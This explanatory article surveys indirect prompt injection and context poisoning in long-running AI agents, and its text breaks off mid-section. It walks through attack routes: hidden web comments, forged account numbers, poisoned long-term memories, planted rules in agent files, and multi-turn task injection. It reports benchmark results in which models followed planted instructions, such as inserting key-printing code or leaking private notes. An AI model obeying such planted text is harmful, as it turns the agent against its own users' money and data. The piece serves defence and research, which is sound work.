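# Context poisoning and indirect prompt injection in long-running AI agents, and how far limits on actions contain the harm

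## AI agents, context windows and indirect prompt injection

An AI agent is a program that gives a large language model (a system that writes text by predicting what comes next) a task and a set of tools, which are functions that do things like search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or pay bills. The user makes a request in plain language, and the agent takes as many steps as the job needs, from a couple of steps to hours of work. Along the way it reads a lot of text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, and anyone who can add to that text may be able to influence what the agent does next. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for an attack that plants text in material the agent will read, to make it act against its user's intent. These attacks still sometimes work, so some defenders limit the agent's actions, hoping to contain the harm regardless of what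 the agent has read.

### The agent loop

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a test environment for agents, include a task in which the user asks for the payment of a bill saved as a text file. An agent with access to the bank account gets there in a loop:

1. The program around the model assembles a text from the developer's instructions, a description of every available tool and the user's request.
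2. The model reads that text and writes out a tool call, meaning the name of a tool plus its arguments. Here it names the file-reading tool and the file.
3. The program runs the call.
4. The program turns the result into text and adds it to what the model has already read.
5. The model reads everything again, now with the bill in it, and proposes a payment with a payee and an amount. The program runs that too, and the cycle goes on until the model writes an answer instead of a call.

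A model's context is all the text it receives before it chooses its next step, and its context window is the most text it can take in at once.

The model does not access the bank account itself. It proposes a call that ordinary software carries out, so other software could inspect the call first and refuse it. The user did not name a payee. The agent took the account number from the file, the only place it was available, so an agent that ignored all outside text would be useless for this job.

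Each part of the context has its usual author, and an outsider has some route into almost all of them:

| Part of the context | Who usually writes it | How an outsider's words get in |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company that built the agent | Rarely, unless the developer copies outside text into them |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever wrote the tool | By publishing a tool that the user then installs |
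| User's request | The user | The user pastes in text from elsewhere |
| The model's earlier output | The model | By steering the model through any other row |
| Tool results | Anyone who can send an email, edit a web page or share a file | Directly |
| Retrieved notes and summaries | The agent, earlier on | Through whatever the agent was reading when it wrote them |

Tool results give outsiders the most opportunity to insert text, because a tool may read from a source that strangers can write to, such as a mailbox. The last row covers stored memory and compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. Both can preserve an outsider's words after the agent first reads them.

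### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

The model receives all the rows of that table as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Developers put markers around the different parts and train models to give a tool result less authority than a user's request. This training makes a model less likely to obey planted text, but nothing in the model makes obedience impossible.

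SQL injection, an old attack on websites, resembles prompt injection but has a much better fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website is vulnerable if it builds a command by inserting a visitor's input directly into the text. A visitor can then type punctuation that ends the intended command and add another, which the database runs. The fix is to send the database the command first, with blanks for the input. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the input, so it treats whatever fills a blank as a value, even if it is spelled exactly like a command.

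In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), identified only as David C, groups SQL injection with several other classic flaws that let an attacker supply data that a system then executes as an instruction. He objects to adding prompt injection to this group because a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions in the first place. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. According to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), the agency thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker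 could do with direct access to the model's tools. It recommends relying more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that constrains the system's actions, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model.

Even if every outside sentence were perfectly marked, an agent could not simply ignore all outside instructions, because users want some of them followed. For example, a user who asks an agent to install something from a website's setup guide wants it to follow instructions written by a stranger.

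### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker. They usually want the model to break its developer's rules, and the attack affects only their own session. In an indirect injection, a third party plants text that the agent reads, and the user is the victim. The planted text can be an instruction that the agent obeys (instruction injection) or false data that the agent trusts while doing the user's task (data injection), such as a forged account number in a bill.

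Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, were the first to describe indirect prompt injection in full. They observed that people had until then assumed the attacker was the user. They built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, and gave them search, email, an address book and a small memory, all filled with prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. In one mock set-up, an incoming email made the assistant forward it to the user's contacts, which makes the email a computer worm. In another, the model saved part of the injection to its memory and read it again after a reset.

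Their multi-stage example starts with a user who asks about Albert Einstein. The assistant fetches an encyclopedia page whose source contains a short comment, invisible to ordinary visitors, that tells the model to search for a particular keyword. The search returns a second text written by the attacker, and the model follows its instructions. The first text has to be short so that it can stay hidden on a page that people read. The user never sees the second text, so it can be as long and blatant as the attacker likes.

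Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but reported no success rates, leaving that measurement to others. They said the injections were rather simple to write and often worked on the first try, though the Copilot attack was much less effective inside larger applications. The models they attacked are now several generations old, so the paper can't show how often such attacks succeed today. But the route they described, from a stranger's page into the context and then into a tool call, is the same as in the loop above.

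### Poisoned context and ordinary mistakes

Context poisoning occurs when false or malicious content stays in an agent's context or stored memory and influences later steps.

Agents can also mislead themselves without an attacker. Suppose an agent reads a calendar at step 3, a colleague then moves the meeting, and at step 30 the agent books a train based on the old time. The outdated result is still in the context and looks the same as a current one. Greshake and colleagues mention real cases from early 2023 in which search chatbots, without being attacked, confused trusted and untrusted sources and cited one another's misinformation. They also suspected that Bing Chat's own earlier answers helped prolong the effects of an injection.

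The damage from an accident and from an attack can look identical, but the falsehoods behind them arise differently. A stale reading is wrong in an arbitrary way, and most arbitrary errors do little harm. An attacker chooses a falsehood for its consequences, puts it where the agent will look, and tries another if the first fails. A developer who finds that an agent mishandles one stale result in a thousand has therefore learned very little about how it will do against an attacker who is searching for that one.

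### How researchers measure attacks

Papers on these attacks repeatedly report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes correctly. Neither means much alone, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

The first version of AgentDojo has four simulated settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The workspace's 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals give 240 cases, and the four settings together give 629. AgentDojo puts the attack text in places that an outsider could realistically write to and that the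 agent will read during the task, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, a short piece of code checks the simulated mailbox or account to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

AgentDojo reports utility both without an attack and under attack, where a case counts only if the agent completes the user's task without any of the attacker's side effects. In 2024 the models solved fewer than 66% of tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, likely because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked on them. Some low attack success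 rates therefore reflect a model's limited ability rather than resistance to injection.

An adaptive attack is designed or revised to defeat the particular defence under test, and a defence meant for real use should be tested against such attacks. AgentDojo can approximate an adaptive attacker by running a collection of attacks and scoring a case as broken if any of them succeeds. This approximation is weak if every attack in the collection is older than the defence, so Debenedetti and colleagues built the environment to let others add new attacks.

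The benchmark is still in use and has grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings, so percentages from different years may be based on different cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare 13 models from six providers. The original tasks are too short to represent long-running agents well, since they need at most 18 tool calls and about 7,000 tokens of data. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) also uses, has longer workflows in shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. It includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that rejects every outside instruction loses utility on it.

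### What people have found on the open web

Benchmarks contain attacks that researchers wrote. Four groups have gone looking for the ones that other people published.

For Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Matching known phrases mostly turned up articles about prompt injection, so they had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match and then checked the results by hand. The remaining cases were largely pranks, notes from site owners about how to summarise their pages, self-promotion aimed at AI search, and attempts to keep AI readers away, one of which sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files. Those looked to Google like individual experiments, with little trace of the stronger techniques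 that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so outsiders can't tell how many cases that added.

In the same week, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten cases that the security company Forcepoint had found on live sites. The injected instructions attempt payment fraud, theft of access keys and file deletion, among other things, and most are placed in page comments, metadata or invisible text. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he gives no example of an agent obeying. A couple of the ten read like jokes, including one that asks for a poem. He thinks the reuse of the same wording across sites hints at organised tooling, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that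 neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that are closer to ordinary crime. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation and the other a fake cryptocurrency service, and the operators first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would find them.

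In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, which is earlier than the one Google used. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Site operators had placed four out of five of these injections. Adding two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which 8,894 were meant to disrupt or degrade the AI system's output, 4,093 were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 13 were meant to extract secrets (some had more than one aim). Fifty-four templates cover 95% of the total. Khodayari and colleagues say that their data do not show coordination, which weakens Sewani's inference, because people copy a well-known line from each other without any tooling.

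A crawl can find injections but can't show whether they worked. Only the operator of an agent that read the page would have a record of that, if one exists. Khodayari and colleagues partly tested this by giving 100 of their injections to 13 models in four page formats, for 5,200 runs in all, and asking the models to summarise the page. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, without the markup that shows a passage is hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, and few of the collected injections attempted theft, so the sample probably contained hardly any that did. The 1.6% therefore mostly describes how models respond to pranks and notices telling them to keep out.

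The scans also miss email, private documents and most social media, which lie outside Common Crawl, as well as injections that a site shows only to visitors that look like AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task outright, but they searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so a high figure was almost certain. None of these searches would have found a false account number on an honest-looking page, because it contains no such phrase.

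## How poisoned content persists and steers later steps

An agent keeps much of what it reads, so planted text can influence a step hours or weeks after the agent first read it. The raw tool result stays in the history until compaction replaces it with a summary. Some agents also save notes to a long-term memory, or edit files they load at the start of every session. An agent that hands part of its job to another agent gets a report back. An attacker's text can pass through all of these routes, and most of them make it look more trustworthy than it did originally.

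| Route | What survives | When it acts | Whose words they now seem to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result left in the history | Everything, word for word | Any later step, until compaction | A website's or a sender's |
| Summary made at compaction | Whatever the summarising model kept | From the next step to the end of the session | Often the user's |
| Long-term memory | A short, reworded note | Any later session with a request that resembles the note | The agent's own |
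| Workspace files and skills | Everything, unless someone edits the file | Every session that loads the file | The user's or the developer's |
| Message from another agent | Whatever that agent put in its report | When the receiving agent reads it | Another agent's |

### Many chances for one injection

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of following a planted instruction each time it reads it. If the instruction stays in the history for n steps and the readings are independent, the chance that the model follows it at least once is 1 − 0.98^n. That is about 18% after 10 steps and 64% after 50, so a one-step test can greatly understate the risk over a long job.

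But the readings aren't independent. The same model is rereading the same words, so if it ignored them at step 4, it will probably ignore them at step 5. If 2% of injections work on the model every time and the other 98% never do, the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps is still 2%. That chance rises to 100% if no run ever contains more than one failure, because the fifty 2% chances then add up. A 2% rate per step is therefore compatible with anywhere from 2% to 100% over a whole run, and the 64% figure comes from assuming that the steps are independent.

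The rate also changes as the run goes on. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted rules in files that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex read, then gave the agents ordinary programming and finance jobs over several sessions, with ten trials of each combination. One rule told the agent to put code that prints the user's private key into every new program file. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. By then the project already contained a file with that code, which Gadgil and colleagues think made the agent less suspicious. Some of the rise may be due to chance, because the same model obeyed in eight of ten trials when they ran the first session on its own.

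Refusing one attack can make an agent less likely to carry out a later one. Another planted rule called for the agent to install an outdated software package with known security holes. When this was the first attack they met, Claude Opus 4.7 installed the package in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50%. Neither installed it in sessions that came after an attempt at the key-printing attack, which both had refused. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the more blatant attack had made the models more cautious.

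The planted text stayed the same in those experiments. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 644 attack cases in 28 simulated environments and found that an attacker who can keep adding text does better. A group of language models plans each attack and rewrites the planted text in response to what the agent does. In one type of attack, called task injection, the attacker splits a goal into several tool calls and invents plausible small tasks that link them to the user's task. Against GPT-4o, the success rate rose from zero to about 80% over five turns.

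They also compared the five-turn attack with a single planted message that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first. On GPT-5.1, the single message worked in 2.08% of cases and the five-turn attack in 21.5%. Five independent tries at 2.08% would succeed only about 10% of the time, so repeat attempts alone don't explain the difference. Neither attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A slower attack scatters hints through product pages and search results until the agent's goal shifts, for instance from the cheapest product to a particular brand. It worked in 5.3% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.7% on GPT-5.1.

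Length can also work against the attacker. If an attack needs six steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all six succeed in only 53% of runs. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to overcome this problem. The attack describes the tools so that the harmful sequence reads like their normal workflow, then uses the tools' output to correct the agent whenever it skips a step or departs from the sequence. On 120 harmful tasks averaging 5.5 tool calls, the attack succeeded up to 96.7% of the time without a defence and 69.2% behind a common safety filter.

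These figures don't apply to an outsider who poisons a web page, because the attacker in ECLIPSE is the agent's own user, who writes the request and also controls the tools' descriptions and outputs. But Zhao and colleagues show that a long chain of actions doesn't have to fail if someone keeps steering it back toward its goal.

### What a summary keeps

Poisoned content can survive compaction, even though a summary drops most of the history, because the model writing the summary is told to keep whatever the next stretch of work will need. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt used by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which tells the model to include progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps and any critical data. A planted sentence that reads like a preference or an unfinished job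 fits that list as well as a real one does. Compaction can also drop genuine safety rules.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, tracked attackers' identifiers (account numbers, email addresses and web addresses) through 1,472 summaries of AgentDojo sessions. The identifier survived in 554 of them, or 38%. With the default prompt of Anthropic's Claude Code, it survived in 26 of 40 banking sessions. When they lengthened sessions by adding harmless tool calls before or after the poisoned item, the identifier survived under that prompt about as often as before, or more often. Their main runs used gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, to write the summaries, so the exact rates may not hold for current products.

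Where the program inserts the summary also matters. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and the program inserted the summary as a user message every time. A stranger's note on a bank transaction, which arrived as a tool result, is then part of a user message, just as the user's own requests are.

They measured the effect of this promotion with Progent, a program that reads the latest user message and lists the tool calls the agent may make. If the attacker's account is on that list, Progent has treated the attacker's text as the user's request. The account appeared on the list in 16 of 30 banking runs when they put the summary in the user message, but never when they put the same summary in a tool result.

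A summary can undo some of this by flagging the planted text as suspicious. Among summaries that kept the identifier, Progent's list included it for 7 of the 230 that contained a word like "injection" or "untrusted", and for 349 of the 536 that did not. Current frontier models add such warnings to planted instructions but rarely to planted data. In one test, the user had already given the account for the rent, and a notice from the attacker stated a different one as fact. Progent then permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote its list and in 59% when another did. It never permitted that payment when it worked from the user's own words.

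This gap is hard to close with a better summariser. An instruction to an AI model stands out in a letter about rent, but a false account number looks like any other. Fei and colleagues prove that a system that sees only the text can separate forged records from genuine ones only as far as the two differ. An attacker who copies the usual format and picks a plausible value leaves no difference to detect.

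The danger doesn't end when the summary drops the planted text. Fei and colleagues tested banking and workspace sessions in which the summary no longer contained the attacker's account, but Progent's list was loose enough to permit the attacker's action. The agent carried out that action in 26 of 80 runs, each time after returning to the poisoned item and rereading the account there.

### Writing, retrieving and using a false memory

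Long-term memory is usually a store of short notes outside the context. When a new request arrives, the program around the model searches the store and adds the closest matches to the context. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that falsely names an attacker's server as the official source for a software package. The agent saves this as an installation tip. When the user asks it to install the package in a later session, the agent recommends the attacker's server.

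A poisoned memory has to get through three stages:

1. **Write.** The agent has to save a note that still carries the attacker's point after it has shortened and reworded the source.
2. **Retrieve.** A later request has to bring the note up ahead of the genuine ones.
3. **Use.** The note has to change the agent's answer or action.

A change that helps an attack at one stage can hurt it at another. Zang and colleagues tested four earlier attacks that pad the planted text with words from likely future requests, so that the search will find the note. The padding cut the share of attacks that survived the writing stage from 59.4% to 47.3%. The rewording then removed some of the added words, which cut retrieval from 93.1% to 77.9%.

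MINJA, an early and much-cited attack, comes from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory several people share, such as hospital staff. They ask normal-looking questions with a false explanation attached, for example that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. The agent saves its answer, including the false link, as an example to follow. A colleague who later asks about the first patient gets the second patient's records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that MINJA got its false records into memory in over 95% of attempts and achieved its goal in over 70% on most datasets.

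Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suspected that those figures depended on a nearly empty memory. They reran the hospital attack with six genuine notes already in memory, two of them about the victim. Success fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama agent still retrieved the poisoned notes nearly every time, but it followed the genuine examples beside them.

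The test covered only one pair of patients, 50 variants of the attack and two weak models. The agent also ranked notes by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This ranking favours a note that mentions only the right patient over one that mentions two patients. Other attacks have succeeded against far more than six genuine notes.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes an attack on a much bigger store. The attacker added 360 invented memories, three for each of 120 test questions, making up 1.2% of the store. The share of correct answers dropped from 85% to 30%, and the search ranked a poisoned memory first for every question. A filter that screened memories on their way into the store had caught 83% of ordinary indirect injections in another test, but it stopped none of the 360 because they contained false statements and no instructions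 for it to detect.

Zang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of memory attacks on stores already full of genuine entries. They combined three agent frameworks with four memory systems and loaded each with 1,000 genuine memories, including the correct answers to the test questions. The attacker never touches the victim's agent, but refines the text on their own copies, working each time on whichever stage is failing, and then publishes it where an agent may read it. On average, 76.1% of the attacks survived being written to memory, and 73.4% of all attacks went on to change what the agent did. Almost all the failures therefore came at the writing stage, and a false note that got into the store usually affected the agent's actions. MINJA, which they adapted to the same conditions, succeeded 48.2% of the time.

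They then varied the conditions:

| Condition | Share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.35% |
| Standard test: 1,000 genuine memories, five retrieved per request | 73.4% |
| 3,000 genuine memories | 59–69% |
| Agent built entirely from parts the attacker had not practised on | 58–64% |
| Poisoned item arrives among ten tool results instead of three | 47–52% |
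| Only one memory retrieved per request | 34–39% |
| Program labels memories from tools as untrusted | 51–56% |
| Program detects and merges conflicting memories | 41–48% |

The last two rows come from a set of eight defences, under which between 41% and 66% of attacks still worked. The attacker didn't know about any of these defences, so one who did would probably succeed more often. But every figure in the table applies only once the agent has read the poisoned text. The attacker still has to get it in front of the agent and guess roughly what the user will later ask about.

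Planted memories can still mislead models that resist planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of AgentLAB's task injections, but the benchmark's memory attacks succeeded against it in 38.8% of cases. Across the six models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the rate ranged from 34.6% to 67.3%. The planted memories describe invented user habits, such as a liking for automated uploads. When the agent later gets a request it would normally handle with care, such as posting a file that contains private data, the invented habit makes the request look routine.

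### Files, skills and messages from other agents

Coding agents often keep their memory in plain text files. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and Codex loads AGENTS.md. These files can point to others with the user's preferences or project notes, which the agent reads if they seem relevant. The files aren't summarised before the agent reads them, so a rule planted in one keeps its exact wording and comes back in every session that loads the file.

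Getting the rule into a memory file is the harder part. Gadgil and colleagues tried to use outside content to make the agents overwrite their own memory files, but this rarely worked in early trials. They say it is easier to get the text in through instruction files that users copy whole from public collections, or through skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. They cite a report by the security company Snyk about malicious skills on the marketplace ClawHub that poisoned agents' memory files. They also describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory files and persisted across projects, sessions and reboots, until Anthropic patched that route.

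Once a rule had been planted, whether the agent followed it depended heavily on the model and on how harmless the rule looked. Opus 4.7 never followed the rule that exposes the private key, but it installed the outdated package in nine of ten trials, presumably because installing a package looks like normal project set-up. GPT-5.5 recommended a planted credit card in all ten trials, and Opus 4.7 in none.

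A model can refuse to follow a planted rule and still leave it in place. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the same attack over several sessions, the planted text was still in the files at the end of 96.7% of Opus 4.7's sequences, the highest share of any model. In the credit card case, Opus 4.7 told the user that the rule looked like an injection, offered to delete it, and left it alone in the meantime. It is reasonable to ask before changing someone else's files, but a weaker model may load them next time.

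GPT-5.2 didn't recognise the package rule as an attack and moved it from a notes file into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. In the key-printing case, the harmful code had spread from the memory file into the project, so deleting the planted rule afterwards would not have removed it.

*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClawTrojan, a benchmark built around attacks that spread over several files. In one example, a project note asks for a short diagnostic section in every release report, and a settings file later defines that section as text from the user's private notes. Neither file looks alarming alone, but when the user asks for a release report, the agent copies private text into a shared document. The benchmark has 339 attacks and 23 harmless or borderline controls, set in office, research, coding and general assistant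 work.

In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 did what the attacker wanted in 95.5% of steps. On two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, they got almost no successful attacks against the same model. The gap is partly due to how they built their benchmark, since they ran each attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired it if it failed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a fairer guide because they didn't use it for this selection, and it did what the attacker wanted in 88.0% of steps.

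Each step also starts from a prepared workspace in which the earlier poisoning has already worked. The benchmark can therefore show that agents act on poisoned files, but not how often a stranger's text would get from the first web page to the last harmful action.

Messages between agents combine features of the other routes. A main agent may send a helper to read twenty web pages and report back. The helper's report is a summary and, like other summaries, tends to keep whatever looks useful. Fei and colleagues list such reports among the ways attacker-written text can end up in the position of a user message. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which malicious instructions passed from agent to agent through ordinary messages and shared memory. The worm that Greshake and colleagues built in 2023 also passed malicious instructions between agents, using email.

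### Cleaning and isolating the context

If planted text does harm because it persists, removing it is an obvious defense. Jiang and colleagues tried two simple measures on AgentLAB. One repeats the user's original request every round to keep the agent on task. The other runs a small classifier over tool results to detect malicious instructions.

The classifier worked well against task injection, cutting the success rate from 79.9% to 12.7% on GPT-4o and from 21.5% to 2.8% on GPT-5.1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences made for one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to long ones, which seems too pessimistic for this classifier against task injection. Their conclusion fits memory poisoning better, where the classifier only lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 55.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 38.8% to 32.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Invented habits don't look like instructions, so the classifier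 had the same problem as the memory filter that let all 360 false notes through.

Repeating the user's request showed almost the opposite pattern on the Claude model, where it cut memory poisoning from 38.8% to 8.1%. On Qwen-3, an open model, task injection worked slightly more often when the request was repeated.

AgentSentry looks for the effect of planted text instead of its wording. According to Tan and colleagues, the defence replays the agent's run around the point where outside content enters, to find where the agent came under outside control, and then cleans the context there. It works on the agent's current reasoning, and they argue that a rule saved to a file needs different treatment.

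Their own defence, DASGuard, guards the files. It sits between the agent and the workspace and handles each write in four steps:

1. It labels content by source. Text from the user or the developer counts as trusted, and text from tools does not.
2. It applies the change to a copy of the file and scans the changed passages for anything that reads like a rule, an order or a lasting preference.
3. For each such passage it looks up where the text came from, what kind of file it is headed for, and whether the user clearly authorised it.
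4. It saves the change, saves a cleaned version, or blocks the write.

When the agent proposes an action outside the workspace, such as sending a message, DASGuard can only allow or block it, because no one can clean up a message after it is sent.

On ClawTrojan with GPT-5.4, DASGuard cut the share of attack steps that succeeded from 95.5% to 15.8%, and the share of attacks in which every step succeeded from 89.1% to 5.9%. With the best of the earlier defences that Tan and colleagues adapted for comparison, 74.3% of attack steps still succeeded.

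Attacks that falsify documents get past DASGuard disproportionately often, with 29.0% of their steps still succeeding, compared with 12.2% for leaks of private information. This fits the pattern elsewhere, because a scanner that looks for rules and orders will find little in a report that makes a false statement. DASGuard also spoiled 13% of the harmless or borderline steps, compared with 1% for the undefended agent, though that figure is rough because the test had only 92 such steps. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested DASGuard against an attacker who knows how it works, and they expect such an attacker to use more specialised language or spread a rule over more files.

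Removing DASGuard's record of earlier findings raised the attack success rate from 15.8% to 20.1%. Removing its source labels raised it to 92.7%, almost as bad as having no defence. The scanner therefore contributes little without labels showing who wrote the text. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a similar result for long-term memory. Systems that judge a note by its content trust injections that sound confident, while trust based on the note's origin holds up much better.

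Isolation goes further by keeping outside text away from the main agent. A helper reads the web page in a separate context and returns only the answer. If the helper can return free text, its answer can carry the injection to the main agent. Restricting the answer to an account number keeps out instructions, but the helper can still return an attacker's account number.

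## How far models resist injected instructions on their own

Since nobody can reliably clean an agent's context, developers also try to build models that can read an injection and carry on with the user's task. They train the model to give some sources more authority than others, mark outside text so the model can tell where it came from, and run classifiers that look for injections. These methods stop more attacks but can't guarantee to stop them all, because each depends on a model's judgement of text the attacker wrote, and nobody can test that judgement on every possible text.

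### Training a model to rank instructions

Markers in the context label each part with a role, such as developer, user or tool. OpenAI calls the ranking of these roles the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from tools has no authority of its own. Training uses examples in which sources conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, a model trained this way should ignore the instruction or mention it to the user.

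How well this works depends on the attacks that appear in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Adversarial training of this kind usually runs in rounds:

1. The attacker writes an injection and plants it in material the model will read.
2. The model works on an ordinary task that involves the material.
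3. The model earns a reward if it finishes the task without obeying the injection, so refusing everything earns nothing.
4. The attacker adjusts to what worked and writes harder injections.

In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. For direct attacks, it reached 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap in the previous generation, where direct attacks rarely succeeded and attacks that arrived through tools succeeded more often.

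By those figures, successful indirect attacks became about 18 times rarer. On a collection of attacks from outside OpenAI, they became only about three times rarer. The two tests count success differently, but part of the gap may exist because OpenAI tested Astra against the same kind of attacker it used in training. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden help, half of the fixed prompts came from a second attacker that hadn't been used in training. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar split for its injection tests.

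Another OpenAI test suggests that the resistance extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks, though it covers only one setting. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions, although OpenAI had repeatedly revised the board to provoke failures.

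Training makes a model more likely to respond correctly to texts that resemble the training examples, so attackers will look for texts that don't. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to Zico Kolter, the chief scientist of Gray Swan, which runs public contests in attacking AI agents. The ranking also needs exceptions, such as for a setup guide that the user wants followed, and the model has to judge how far each exception extends.

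### Marking text from outside

A role label appears once, at the start of a tool result that may run to thousands of words. Spotlighting makes the origin of the text easier to track. The program changes outside text before adding it to the context and includes an explanation of the change for the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists the technique among Microsoft's defences.

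The simplest version puts a marker before and after the outside text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the marker can write a false ending, so that the rest of the injection seems to be outside the marked text. The program can prevent this by choosing a random marker each time. A stronger version puts a special character between all the words of the outside text, so the model can tell at any point in a long document that it is still reading outside text. The strongest version encodes the whole text in a different set of symbols, which the model has to decode as it reads. This makes injected instructions look very different from the user's, but weaker models make more mistakes when reading the encoded text.

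Spotlighting marks text to show the model where it came from, for example by putting a special character between the words. Unlike the fix for SQL injection, this doesn't make it impossible for the model to follow injected instructions. Whether it does depends on its training.

### Classifiers that look for injections

A classifier is usually a separate, smaller model that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program removes the text, warns the agent or stops the task. The agent's model is unchanged, but fewer attacks reach it. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan search results, web pages, emails and files before the planning model receives them. Further checks look for signs of injection while the model reads.

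The threshold is hard to choose because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about eight pages with injections per million in their crawl. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every eight real ones, and an agent that stopped at each of them would be very annoying to use. A developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but this lets more attacks through. The trade-off could be easier for email to a targeted company, which may contain far more injections than the open web.

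A classifier is also a model that reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to fool both it and the agent. If anyone can download or rent the classifier, the attacker can test attacks on it first. It can only detect text that looks like an attack, so planted falsehoods often get past it.

Google writes that "no detector catches every injection attempt", so it adds fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses Gemini may open or send information to.

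### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) examines 12 defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, including spotlighting, special training and classifiers. The papers that introduced most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

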